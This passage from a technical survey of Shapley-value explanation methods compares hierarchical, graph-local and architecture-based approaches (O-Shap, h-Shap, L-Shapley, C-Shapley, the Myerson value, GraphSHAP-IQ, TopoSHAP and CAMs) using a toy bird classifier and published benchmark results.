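Regions grouped by colour may not match what matters to the classifier. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use the classifier to build the hierarchy of regions. They require the hierarchy to satisfy the "positive T-property", which means that if the model detects a category in one region, it must also detect it in every larger region of the hierarchy that contains the first. Rectangles can violate this property. For example, a larger rectangle may add so much clutter around a dog's face that the model no longer detects a dog.

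O-Shap starts with segments bounded by detected edges. It runs the model on one segment at a time, with the rest of the image masked, and merges adjacent segments that produce similar outputs. It repeats this until the whole image is one region, then computes Owen values.

Zhou and colleagues' proof that this procedure guarantees the T-property assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. Neural networks don't generally behave this way, and neither does the bird classifier, which outputs 0 for the head, 0 for a wing and 1 for both. The proof also requires all merged segments to have similar scores, which can't remain true if merging continues until nothing is left to merge.

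Their argument for replacing the ordinary dummy axiom is also mistaken. They say the axiom would give zero to every pixel in a region whose pixels can stand in for one another, but the bird's wings can stand in for each other and the Shapley value still gives each of them 1/6.

None of this prevents O-Shap from working well in practice, and the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs are mixed:

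| Method | Overlap with object | Bounding-box score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Shap | 0.338 | 0.471 | 2.52 |
| SHAP | 0.278 | 0.615 | 3.65 |
| h-Shap | 0.225 | 0.494 | 0.48 |

O-Shap has the best overlap of the seven methods tested, but it scores worse than both SHAP and h-Shap on bounding boxes. A full expansion down to 50,176 pixels would take billions of model calls, so a run time of 2.5 seconds suggests that the program stops at much larger segments. To show that the segmentation matters, Zhou and colleagues compare O-Shap with versions that use rectangles and SLIC superpixels, but the comparison is a set of heat maps for six images. They don't compare O-Shap with ShapBPT.

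### When the regions don't fit

All these hierarchies group only adjacent pixels, so they have trouble with evidence in distant parts of an image. Two equally important pieces, like the bird's wings, can end up in different branches and receive different credit. Rashid and colleagues stress that their regions can always be refined, unlike those of LIME. Refinement helps when a region is too coarse, but it wouldn't help patch 3, which gets zero credit even after every patch has been split off.

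Averaging over different trees would help. The bird's patches can be divided into a pair and a single patch in three ways, with Owen values of (3/4, 1/4, 0), (3/4, 0, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Their average is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which equals the Shapley values. In any game, averaging over all assignments of players to places in the tree gives the Shapley values, because it restores full symmetry, the one axiom that was missing. But most of these assignments scatter each group's pixels across the whole image, so the groups are no longer regions. For objects that straddle two quadrants, Teneggi and colleagues suggest the more modest step of shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps.

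Evidence that has to be combined is a more serious problem for h-Shap. If the bird's head is in one quadrant and its wings are in another, those two quadrants each get 1/2 in the first round. The method then examines each one with the rest of the image blanked out, and the classifier outputs 0 every time. With a threshold of zero, h-Shap discards all the pieces and returns an empty map. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is the method's most important limitation, and intend the method for local findings that are sufficient on their own.

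Even a single infected cell is no longer sufficient when the regions are smaller than the cell. On the malaria images, h-Shap still worked when its regions were somewhat smaller than the parasite, but the map broke down at 5 by 5 pixels because the classifier couldn't recognise such small fragments. Teneggi and colleagues reply that a user can detect this by trying successively smaller sizes, which takes no extra computation. The Owen recursion is less vulnerable, since it also tests each fragment with the neighbouring half visible. But when no segment is recognisable by itself, the bird's head, its wings and the sky would all score 0, and O-Shap's merging rule would have no basis for merging the head with a wing instead of with the sky.

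The regions may also have nothing to do with what the model uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that *Explain Any Concept* could explain medical images in terms of unrelated concepts like cats or trains. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, found a different failure on breast ultrasound images, where some of its explanations covered almost the whole image and others were tiny fragments. The large ones gave *Explain Any Concept* the best insertion score of all the methods on a public dataset, 0.87, because showing a classifier nearly the entire image preserves its prediction.

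Kong and colleagues replaced SAM with a version fine-tuned on medical images and guided it with Grad-CAM and LIME. They kept the number of segments small enough to compute the Shapley values without sampling or a surrogate. They also had to change the fill for removed segments, because their classifier gave an all-black image a 96% probability of being a benign tumour. Their method, LCE, scored 0.56 on the public dataset, compared with 0.51 for LIME and 0.18 for *Explain Any Concept*, on a measure they designed themselves that penalises large explanations. Five sonographers also compared LCE with six other methods, not including *Explain Any Concept*, and chose its explanations as the best an average of 64 times, compared with 56 for the runner-up. A weakness of LCE is that it may never assign a Shapley value to evidence that both Grad-CAM and LIME miss, because they influence which segments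 become players.

Rashid and colleagues think the underlying problem is a fixed set of segments, because an explanation can't recover a detail that the segmentation missed. SAM's segments can't simply replace their tree, since they overlap and aren't nested. As future work, the researchers propose painting the segments from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps, then merging neighbours into a tree. Newer segmentation models such as *SAM 3* (2025), which takes a short phrase like "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in the image, offer another way to choose the players. A user could name the players in advance and compute their Shapley values directly, but a cue the user hadn't thought to name would get no separate score.

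## Coalitions limited to neighbours in a graph

L-Shapley and C-Shapley keep every pixel or word as a player, rather than merging pixels into regions, and leave out most of the coalitions. Chen and colleagues, who introduced both methods, assume that a feature interacts mainly with nearby features. In their film review example, which begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", they expect the effect of "not" to depend mostly on the two adjectives and less on words further away.

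A graph defines which features are close to each other. The words of a text form a chain, with an edge between consecutive words. The pixels of an image form a grid, with an edge between pixels that share a side. The distance between two features is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the $k$-neighbourhood $N_k(i)$ contains feature $i$ and every feature within distance $k$ of it.

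### Local and connected coalitions

L-Shapley ("L" for local) of order $k$ is the exact Shapley value of feature $i$ in a small game whose only players are the features in $N_k(i)$:

$$\hat\phi_i^k = \sum_{S \subseteq N_k(i) \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N_k(i)|-|S|-1)!}{|N_k(i)|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

All features outside the neighbourhood stay absent. Each feature has its own small game, and the games of nearby features overlap, so some model calls can be used for several features.

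On a chain, this works out to $4^k$ calls per word. Grids are much more expensive because the neighbourhood grows in two directions:

| Order $k$ | Calls per word on a chain | Pixels in a grid neighbourhood | Coalitions of those pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 64 | 25 | 33.6 million |

Chen and colleagues report that order $k$ on a grid takes $2^{4k^2}$ model calls per pixel. This is slightly too low for order 1, where a direct count gives 23 distinct coalitions per pixel instead of 16. It is too high for larger orders, but order 2 is still impractical for most images.

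C-Shapley ("C" for connected) also drops every coalition that has a gap in it. At order 2, L-Shapley still runs the model on "It not heartwarming", a phrase that hardly occurs in real text. C-Shapley assumes that "not" contributes about as much there as it does to "not heartwarming". Its formula is

$$\tilde\phi_i^k = \sum_{U \in \mathcal{C}_k(i)} \frac{2}{(u+2)(u+1)u}\,\bigl[v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

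where $\mathcal{C}_k(i)$ contains the connected subsets of $N_k(i)$ that include $i$, and $u$ is the number of features in $U$. For text, these subsets are simply runs of consecutive words. There are $(k+1)^2$ of them for a word in the middle of a text, so the cost per word grows with the square of $k$ instead of exponentially.

### Where the weights come from

The weight in C-Shapley is the probability that the arrival of word $i$ produces exactly the run $U$ when the words of a long text arrive in random order. When $i$ arrives, the words already present form separate runs, and $i$ joins the runs next to it into one. That run is exactly $U$ if the other $u - 1$ words of $U$ have already arrived and the two words bordering $U$ have not.

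Only the order of these $u + 2$ words matters. Of their $(u+2)!$ possible orders, the favourable ones start with the rest of $U$ in any order, continue with $i$, and end with the two bordering words in either order. The probability is therefore

$$\frac{(u-1)!\;2!}{(u+2)!} = \frac{2}{(u+2)(u+1)u}.$$

A word on its own gets a weight of 1/3, a pair 1/12 and a run of three 1/30.

*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review of methods that rank the nodes of a network, derives the general weight $(u-1)!\,b!/(u+b)!$ for a connected set with $b$ bordering nodes. Chen and colleagues use this weight with $b = 2$. A run at the start or end of a text has only one bordering word, so its weight is $1/((u+1)u)$. The whole text has none, so its weight is $1/u$.

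The difference is larger on a grid. A single pixel inside an image has four bordering pixels, so its weight should be 1/5, but the published formula gives 1/3. A two-by-two block has eight bordering pixels, so its weight should be 1/1,980, but the formula gives 1/60.

### The bird on a chain

The bird classifier shows what these methods lose. Place its three patches on a chain in the order 1–2–3, so that the head (patch 1) is next to one wing (patch 2) but not the other (patch 3). At order 1, L-Shapley computes the values as follows:

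- Patch 1 has only patch 2 as a neighbour. It adds 0 to the empty picture and 1 to patch 2, so its score is 1/2.
- Patch 2 has both other patches as neighbours, so its score is its true Shapley value, 1/6.
- Patch 3 has only patch 2 as a neighbour. Two wings without a head are never a bird, so its score is 0.

The scores add up to 2/3, although the classifier's output is 1. Efficiency fails because each score comes from a different small game, so the scores need not add up to the output. Patch 3 loses its credit, an error called structural bias, because it only matters together with the head, which is two steps away.

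The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, also uses a graph but keeps the total right. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) gives the reasoning behind it: players who are not connected should not be able to cooperate, so a disconnected coalition should be worth the sum of its connected pieces. This defines a new value function,

$$v_G(S) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{K}(S)} v(T),$$

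where $\mathcal{K}(S)$ contains the connected pieces of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game. For the bird, the coalition of patches 1 and 3 now has a value of $v(\{1\}) + v(\{3\}) = 0$ instead of 1. Only coalitions that contain both patch 1 and patch 2 are worth anything, so these two patches get 1/2 each and patch 3 gets nothing.

| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Total |
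|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| L-Shapley, order 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C-Shapley, order 2, published weights | 7/60 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/5 |
| C-Shapley, order 2, corrected weights | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Myerson value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues show that C-Shapley over the whole graph equals the Myerson value if the model is additive over disconnected pieces, meaning that $v = v_G$. (This also requires the corrected weights.) But the Myerson value then equals the ordinary Shapley value too, because the two games are the same. The bird classifier isn't additive, because the head and the far wing produce a "bird" together but nothing separately. C-Shapley and the Myerson value therefore disagree about patch 2. When patch 2 is removed from the full picture, C-Shapley uses the classifier's output on the remaining two patches together, which is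 1, while the Myerson value uses the sum of their separate outputs, which is 0.

Besides efficiency within each connected piece, the Myerson value satisfies the fairness axiom, which says that adding an edge changes the values of the two players it connects by the same amount. Adding an edge between patches 1 and 3 would connect every pair of patches directly, so the Myerson values would equal the ordinary Shapley values. Patches 1 and 3 would each gain 1/6, and patch 2 would lose 1/3.

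Computing the Myerson value takes one model call per connected coalition. A review of 325 words, the average length in one of the experiments below, needs about 53,000 calls, which is a lot but feasible. The computation is infeasible for the pixels of an MNIST digit. If every other column and the bottom row are present, each of the remaining 378 pixels touches a present pixel, so adding any subset of them keeps the coalition connected. There are therefore at least $2^{378}$ connected coalitions.

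In Myerson's setting, players without a connection can't cooperate. *Agents that Matter* (2026) uses the Myerson value in a setting close to this one, to divide credit among AI agents that communicate over a network. But two pixels on opposite sides of an image both feed into the same classifier, and an edge in the grid means only that two pixels are next to each other.

### Two error bounds

Chen and colleagues prove that their scores are close to the Shapley values when distant features are nearly independent. Their value function is the expected log-probability of the label given the present features,

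$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(Y \mid x_S)\bigr],$$

where the label $Y$ is drawn from the model's prediction for the complete input. They measure dependence with the absolute mutual information,

$$I_a(X; X' \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}\left|\log \frac{P(X, X' \mid Z)}{P(X \mid Z)\,P(X' \mid Z)}\right|,$$

which is zero exactly when $X$ and $X'$ are independent given $Z$. It is at least as large as ordinary mutual information.

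The theorem for L-Shapley requires a set $S$ inside the neighbourhood $N_k(i)$, with $i$ in it, such that

$$I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U, Y) \le \varepsilon$$

for every set $U$ of other features in $S$ and every set $V$ of features outside it. In words, once any selection of nearby features is known, the distant features say almost nothing more about feature $i$, whether or not the label is known as well. The expected error of L-Shapley is then at most $4\varepsilon$:

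$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat\phi_i^k - \phi_i\bigr| \le 4\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares what feature $i$ adds to a large coalition with what it adds to the nearby part of that coalition. The difference between the two is a difference of two log-ratios, one with the label and one without. Each log-ratio has an average size of at most $\varepsilon$, so their difference has an average size of at most $2\varepsilon$. The other $2\varepsilon$ is needed only if $S$ is smaller than the neighbourhood.

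For C-Shapley, the bound is $\mathbb{E}|\tilde\phi_i^k - \phi_i| \le 6\varepsilon$. It also requires that feature $i$ depend equally little on features that are neither in nor adjacent to a connected set $U$ containing $i$, given the rest of $U$. The extra $2\varepsilon$ comes from dropping the coalitions with gaps. Both bounds limit the average error over inputs, so the error for a particular image can be larger.

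The C-Shapley theorem doesn't hold with the published weights. Suppose the label depends on a single word in the middle of a long text, and all the other words are random and independent. Then $\varepsilon = 0$, and the word's Shapley value is the entire amount to be shared. L-Shapley gives the word this full amount, but C-Shapley at order 1 multiplies it by the sum of the weights, $\tfrac13 + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{30} = \tfrac8{15}$. The weights add up to 1 only if bordering words outside the neighbourhood don't count, and at order 1 they are then the same as L-Shapley's.

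### Can $\varepsilon$ be small for an image?

The condition with the label excludes models that combine evidence from distant places. Suppose two pixels at opposite corners of an image are independently black or white with equal probability, and the label is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Their dependence without the label is zero, but once the label is known, either pixel determines the other, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 bit. The Shapley value of each pixel is half a bit, but L-Shapley with a small neighbourhood gives both pixels zero. L-Shapley could fail in the same way on a real classifier that recognises a bicycle by its two wheels, or tells a 3 from an 8 by comparing several parts of the outline.

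The condition without the label seems implausible for images, whatever the classifier does. It must hold even when $U$ is empty, so a pixel has to be almost independent of all the pixels outside its neighbourhood when none of its neighbours are known. At order 1, those outside pixels start two steps away, and in a handwritten digit they predict the pixel quite well. It would be more reasonable to assume that distant pixels become uninformative once the nearer ones are known, but the condition requires more than that.

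The bound of $4\varepsilon$ would also be useful only if $\varepsilon$ were tiny. With two equally likely classes, the pixels of an MNIST digit share at most 1 bit, so their average share is again no more than 0.0013. The bound is smaller than this average only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003 bits. Chen and colleagues don't report an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for any of their datasets, and it is hard to see how they could have obtained a useful one. They trained their MNIST classifier on 12,000 images. In a sample of that size, even two independent pixels that are each black half the time would show an apparent dependence of about 0.01 bits by chance, around 30 times this limit. Estimating $\varepsilon$ for the theorem would also require finding the largest dependence over an exponential number of sets $U$ and $V$.

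Showing that $\varepsilon$ is large would be easier, since a single distant pixel that predicts pixel $i$ is enough. The bounds explain what kind of dependence causes errors, but they don't provide a numerical guarantee for photographs or handwritten digits.

### Experiments with four calls per feature

The experiments rely on the bounds even less, because the theorems concern conditional probabilities, while the experiments use baseline value functions that replace absent words with padding and absent pixels with the average pixel strength. Each method could make four model calls per word or pixel, which for text was enough to run L-Shapley at order 1.

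C-Shapley used a regression in place of the formula above. It ran the model on every sequence of up to four consecutive words, or every square of up to four by four pixels, and fitted an additive model to the outputs with KernelSHAP's weights. Because the regression used only these subsets, KernelSHAP's guarantee of exact Shapley values doesn't apply to it.

There were three text classifiers:

| Dataset | Model | Average length | Accuracy |
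|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Convolutional network on words | 326 words | 90.1% |
| AG news, four topics | Convolutional network on characters | 43 words | 90.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, ten topics | LSTM | 108 words | 70.8% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text in order and carries information forward from earlier words. The researchers masked the top-ranked words of 1,000 test examples and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on the film reviews, and both new methods beat the others on the news. On Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley did best by a large margin, while L-Shapley did poorly, along with KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest that the LSTM picks up fairly long phrases, which a neighbourhood of three words would miss. The film-review network's convolutional filters, by contrast, cover three words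 at a time, the same span as L-Shapley's neighbourhood.

The image experiments used only the 3s and 8s from MNIST and the deer and horses from CIFAR-10, with classifiers that were 99.7% and 96.1% accurate. They left out L-Shapley because it required too much computation. On both datasets, masking the pixels that C-Shapley ranked highest reduced the log-odds more than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP, permutation sampling or a gradient map. For a 3 misclassified as an 8 and an 8 misclassified as a 3, the top-ranked pixels were those that could form the wrong digit.

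These are good results for so few model calls, but they are weak evidence that distant interactions don't matter. With four calls per pixel, permutation sampling can complete only about four passes, so its estimates are extremely noisy. C-Shapley could beat it by being less noisy, even if restricting coalitions to neighbours makes its estimates heavily biased. Averaging over small squares also gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so the top pixels tend to form patches. Masking a patch may remove more information than masking the same number of scattered pixels.

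The MNIST network was also a favourable case. It has two convolutional layers with pooling, followed by a single linear layer. Each input to the linear layer depends on a window of about 16 by 16 pixels, and the layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs. Pixels too far apart to share a window can interact only when the final scores are converted into probabilities.

### Later tests on text

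In a later comparison, permutation sampling had a larger budget and outperformed both methods. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) tested several methods on two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB. One of the three classifiers was BERT, a transformer whose attention layers let any word directly affect any other. The table gives the average drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-ranked 20% of words, so a larger drop is better.

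| Dataset and model | L-Shapley | C-Shapley | Permutation sampling | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, LSTM | 0.431 | 0.423 | 0.450 | 0.441 |
| SST, convolutional | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.487 | 0.434 |
| SST, BERT | 0.435 | 0.410 | 0.462 | 0.464 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.637 | 0.629 | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.623 | 0.613 | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.347 | 0.331 | 0.355 | 0.335 |

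Permutation sampling with 100 samples beat L-Shapley and C-Shapley in all six cases, although it took far more computation. On SST, L-Shapley and C-Shapley also did worse than leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and ignores interactions. When annotators guessed an LSTM's prediction from the top-ranked words, they matched it for 82% of reviews with leave-one-out, 78% with permutation sampling, 75% with L-Shapley and 73% with C-Shapley.

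The gap was smallest for BERT on IMDB, and on SST it was largest for the convolutional network, then BERT, then the LSTM. One might expect it to be largest for BERT if the locality assumption were the main problem. It isn't clear that this test can detect the problem, though, because a method can evidently do well on it without accurate Shapley values. HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji introduced in the same paper, did best in all six cases, and it scores each word by running the model on that word alone.

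HEDGE also builds a hierarchy of phrases by splitting the text where the interaction is weakest. It makes the same assumption as L-Shapley and considers only a few neighbouring phrases. *PE* (2024) criticises it for neglecting interactions between words that aren't next to each other.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of L-Shapley to transformers that summarise articles and answer questions. The players are sentences, phrases or words. L-Shapley identified influential text better than the Partition Explainer on all five combinations of dataset and model, though on one the scores were almost equal (30.8 and 30.7). It beat leave-one-out on four combinations and tied on the fifth, so interactions between neighbours carried some information. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more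 people thought the explanations of summaries were faithful when they came from a variant of LIME than when they came from L-Shapley.

Their version hides text only within the neighbourhood and leaves everything further away in place, while the original hides everything outside the neighbourhood. For the bird on its chain, their version with Shapley weights would give (1, 1/6, 1/2), compared with (1/2, 1/6, 0) for the original. If distant features had no effect on a player's contribution, the two versions would agree. Running both would therefore test the locality assumption for a particular input with fairly little computation. Here the two versions' scores differ by 1/2 for both patch 1 and patch 3, which suggests that the chain is missing a link between these patches.

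### Choosing a better graph

*GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser to connect grammatically related words in a text, rather than connecting the words in a chain. Its example is a review that calls a film "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour". In the parser's graph, "not" is connected to "good" only through "bad". The ordinary Shapley value of "good" includes its contribution to coalitions with "not" but without "bad", where "not good" sounds negative. Zhang and colleagues prefer a value that gives such disconnected coalitions no weight, and argue that the Shapley value is the wrong target for graph-structured data.

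This makes sense for explaining the review, but it could hide a fault when the purpose is to explain the classifier. A classifier that combines "not" with "good" whenever both words occur would get the review's meaning wrong, and the method leaves out the coalition that shows this most directly.

Attention weights may be a poor source for the graph in a transformer, even though they determine how much information passes between words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared them with Shapley interaction values on selected sentences and found only weak and inconsistent correlations. This analysis was preliminary, but it suggests that a graph of strong attention weights could easily leave out pairs of words that matter jointly. Graph neural networks are a more promising case, because the number of layers can be used to prove that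 distant nodes do not interact.

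## Exact values from the structure of the network

The error bounds for L-Shapley assume that distant features in the data are nearly independent, which is impractical to check for thousands of pixels. A network's architecture can sometimes rule out an interaction whatever the data look like, because two inputs cannot interact if no step of the computation combines them. Skipping the coalitions that would measure that interaction then introduces no error.

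Muschalik and colleagues use this fact to compute exact Shapley values for graph neural networks. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, works for molecules with dozens of atoms. Convolutional networks for images have a similar structure, but their receptive fields contain too many pixels for the method to be practical.

### What a node can see

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers, which for an atom might encode its chemical element. Each layer updates every node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. After $\ell$ layers, a node's numbers depend only on nodes at most $\ell$ edges away. These nodes form the receptive field $N_i$ of node $i$, and the final list of numbers is the node's embedding. To make one prediction for the whole graph, the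 network pools the embeddings, usually by adding or averaging them, and passes the result to an output layer.

In GraphSHAP-IQ, the players are the nodes. The method makes a node absent by replacing its features with the average over the graph, and leaves the edges in place. For a classifier, $v(S)$ is the logit of the predicted class, which is its score before conversion to a probability.

### Which interactions are zero

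The central result follows in three steps.

1. Masking a node outside $N_i$ doesn't change the embedding of node $i$. If $v_i(T)$ is that embedding when only the nodes in $T$ are present, then $v_i(T) = v_i(T \cap N_i)$.
2. Suppose a set $S$ contains a node $j$ outside $N_i$. The interaction of $S$ in the game $v_i$ is a sum over the subsets of $S$ with alternating signs. These subsets form pairs that differ only in $j$. Both members of a pair give the same embedding but have opposite signs, so they cancel and the interaction is zero.
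3. If the pooling and the output layer are linear, $v$ is a weighted sum of the embeddings plus a constant, and its interactions are the same weighted sum of theirs. So $m(S) = 0$ unless $S$ fits inside the receptive field of at least one node.

The algorithm evaluates only the sets that pass this test:

1. List every subset of every receptive field, without duplicates.
2. Run the network on each subset, with all other nodes masked.
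3. Compute the interaction of each subset from these outputs. No further model calls are necessary, because every subset of a listed set is also on the list.
4. Split each interaction equally among its members and add up the shares.

For a graph with $n$ nodes whose largest receptive field has $m$ nodes, this takes at most $n \cdot 2^m$ model calls. This bound grows linearly with $n$ but exponentially with $m$. For example, a one-layer network on a chain of 30 atoms needs 116 calls, compared with about a billion to evaluate all coalitions.

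GraphSHAP-IQ and L-Shapley would score the bird classifier differently. With the patches on a chain in the order 1–2–3, L-Shapley of order 1 gave them scores of 1/2, 1/6 and 0. A one-layer graph network could implement the classifier on this chain, because the middle node sees all three patches. GraphSHAP-IQ would then run all eight coalitions and return the exact values, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. L-Shapley runs the same eight coalitions to score patch 2, but uses only four of them for each of patches 1 and 3. Two nodes can interact whenever they share a receptive field, so they may be up to $2\ell$ edges apart. L-Shapley therefore becomes exact for these networks at order $2\ell$, but at that order its neighbourhoods are much larger than the receptive fields.

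### Molecules and water pipes

Muschalik and colleagues trained three common types of graph network on eight chemical datasets. Density in the table is the percentage of all possible edges that are present. The speed-ups compare the number of model calls with the number needed to evaluate all coalitions.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Density | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
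| Benzene | 20.6 | 22.8 | $10^4$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| FluorideCarbonyl | 21.4 | 21.6 | $10^4$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| AlkaneCarbonyl | 21.4 | 21.5 | $10^4$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 18.3 | $10^5$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| ENZYMES | 32.6 | 32.0 | $10^6$ | $10^4$ | $10^3$ |
| BZR | 35.8 | 13.0 | $10^8$ | $10^6$ | $10^4$ |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 42.4 | $10^5$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10.6 | $10^9$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |

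The graphs in PROTEINS and COX2 are about the same size, but those in PROTEINS are four times as dense and benefit far less from GraphSHAP-IQ. For one 30-atom molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset, the method needed 7,693 model calls instead of about a billion. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 calls when the model had one or two layers, but exact computation remains infeasible for others. When a receptive field had more than 23 nodes, and so required over eight million calls, the researchers used an upper bound on the number of calls instead of counting them.

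In a benzene molecule with 21 atoms, the largest positive interaction was among all six carbon atoms of the ring. In the Mutagenicity example, the interactions along the bonds of a nitrogen dioxide group contributed more than the nitrogen atom alone, which fits what chemists know about this group. In a model of Hanoi's water network, a graph network predicted what fraction of the nodes chlorine would reach after some time. The interactions spread in the direction of the water flow, though most of the effect came from individual nodes.

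For graphs that are too dense for the full calculation, GraphSHAP-IQ can approximate the values by ignoring interactions above a chosen size. Removing interactions that the architecture forces to be zero also improved the accuracy of every sampling method tested except permutation sampling.

### What a nonlinear output layer changes

The third step of the proof fails if the output layer is nonlinear. Suppose two nodes with no common receptive field have embeddings $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output layer squares their sum. The result, $h_1^2 + 2h_1h_2 + h_2^2$, contains the product of the embeddings, so the two nodes interact. Converting logits into probabilities has a similar effect, so an exact explanation of a logit is not an exact explanation of the probability, even if the output layer is linear.

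Muschalik and colleagues tested this on the Mutagenicity data by training one network with a linear output layer and another with a small two-layer network in its place. The two were about equally accurate, but the second had many interactions outside the receptive fields. Simpler explanations, which score only single nodes and pairs, still looked similar for both networks and highlighted nitrogen dioxide in each. They warn that many Shapley-based methods for graphs assume, without checking, that such distant interactions are negligible.

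### Sampling on graphs

Sampling works with any output layer. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) reviews earlier Shapley methods for static graphs, including GraphSVX, SubgraphX and GNNShap (2024). GraphSVX applies KernelSHAP to nodes and their features. SubgraphX searches for an important subgraph and scores the candidates with estimated Shapley values, so it returns one connected piece of the graph rather than a score for every node.

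*TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) extends permutation sampling to nodes, edges and rings, each treated as a separate player. The paper first tests the method on ordinary molecular graphs, where chemists know which atoms should matter. The table gives the overlap with those atoms, from 0 to 1. The pruning variant starts with every player and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces the output least.

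| Dataset | TopoSHAP scores | TopoSHAP pruning | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 0.859 | 0.969 | 0.796 |
| FluorideCarbonyl | 0.507 | 0.340 | 0.439 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.344 |
| AlkaneCarbonyl | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.296 |
| Seconds per molecule | 3.3–4.0 | 0.33–0.67 | 21–52 |

Sampled Shapley values beat SubgraphX on all four datasets and took much less time. The comparison does not include GraphSHAP-IQ, which could provide exact values for many of these molecules if the output layer is linear. Overlap with the atoms chemists would choose also isn't a direct measure of accuracy, because a network may rely on other atoms.

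Adding rings as players created a new problem with absent features. A ring's features are usually the sum of its atoms' features, so if the atoms are absent but the ring is present, the network still receives information about the atoms. Papillon and Miolane found that some explanations for benzene kept the ring and discarded its edges. Giving every ring the same constant features raised the overlap of the pruned explanations on Benzene from 0.509 to 0.725, although this also meant training a new network.

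Sussek and Heindorf's method is for graphs that change over time, such as a record of which users edited which Wikipedia pages. The players are events, each an edge with a time and some features. Only earlier events within a few steps of the target can affect a prediction, so the method can leave out all the others without error. But the number of remaining events grows exponentially with the number of steps and may still be large, so the method estimates their Shapley values with KernelSHAP. It replaces an absent event with an average one, because deleting events could disconnect the graph.

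A second version divides each event's value among its features, its timing and its source node. It uses Owen values with one group per event, so the parts add up to the event's Shapley value. Sampling $k$ coalitions of events and $l$ coalitions of features takes on the order of $k \cdot l$ model calls per event. The timing attributions revealed that a widely used implementation of a temporal graph network was extracting timestamps incorrectly.

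### Why exactness doesn't reach pixels

Muschalik and colleagues suggest extending their result to convolutional networks. Their argument applies directly because each position in a convolutional layer also combines values from a small neighbourhood. The difficulty is the size of the receptive fields, which already reach 7 by 7 pixels after three layers of 3 by 3 filters.

| Layers | Pixels in a receptive field | Subsets per field | Bound for a 224 by 224 image |
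|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 512 | 26 million calls |
| 2 | 25 | 33.6 million | $1.7 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 3 | 49 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ |

Neighbouring fields overlap, but removing the duplicate subsets would save less than a quarter of the calls with one layer and even less with two or three. At a billion model calls per second, the three-layer network would still take more than 800 years per image. Real photo classifiers have many more layers. ResNet-50 has average pooling and a linear output layer, so its logits meet the linearity condition, but each of its final positions can depend on the whole photograph. Every subset of pixels then fits inside a receptive field, so the proof excludes none of them. Using image regions as the players doesn't help, since each field also contains every region.

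### Class activation maps as Shapley values

The linear end of such a network does allow exact values if the players are positions in its last feature map. For ResNet-50 and a 224 by 224 image, this map has only 7 by 7 positions. Each position $j$ has one number $A^i_j$ in every channel $i$. The network averages each channel over the $d$ positions and takes a weighted sum, so the logit of a class is

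$$y = \beta + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_i w_i A^i_j.$$

If an absent position has zeros in all channels, the logit is a constant plus one term per position. The game is therefore additive, and the Shapley value of position $j$ is that position's term, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i w_i A^i_j$, which can be computed without evaluating any coalitions. Apart from the factor $1/d$, this is the formula for a class activation map, a heat map that researchers had used for years without reference to Shapley values.

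*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives this result by replacing the function from feature map to output with its first-order Taylor expansion around the full input. The expansion is exact for the last feature map and the logit, because that function is already linear, but it is only an approximation for an earlier layer. For example, if the output is the product of two activations that both equal 1, the expansion gives each activation a value of 1, while the true Shapley values are 1/2.

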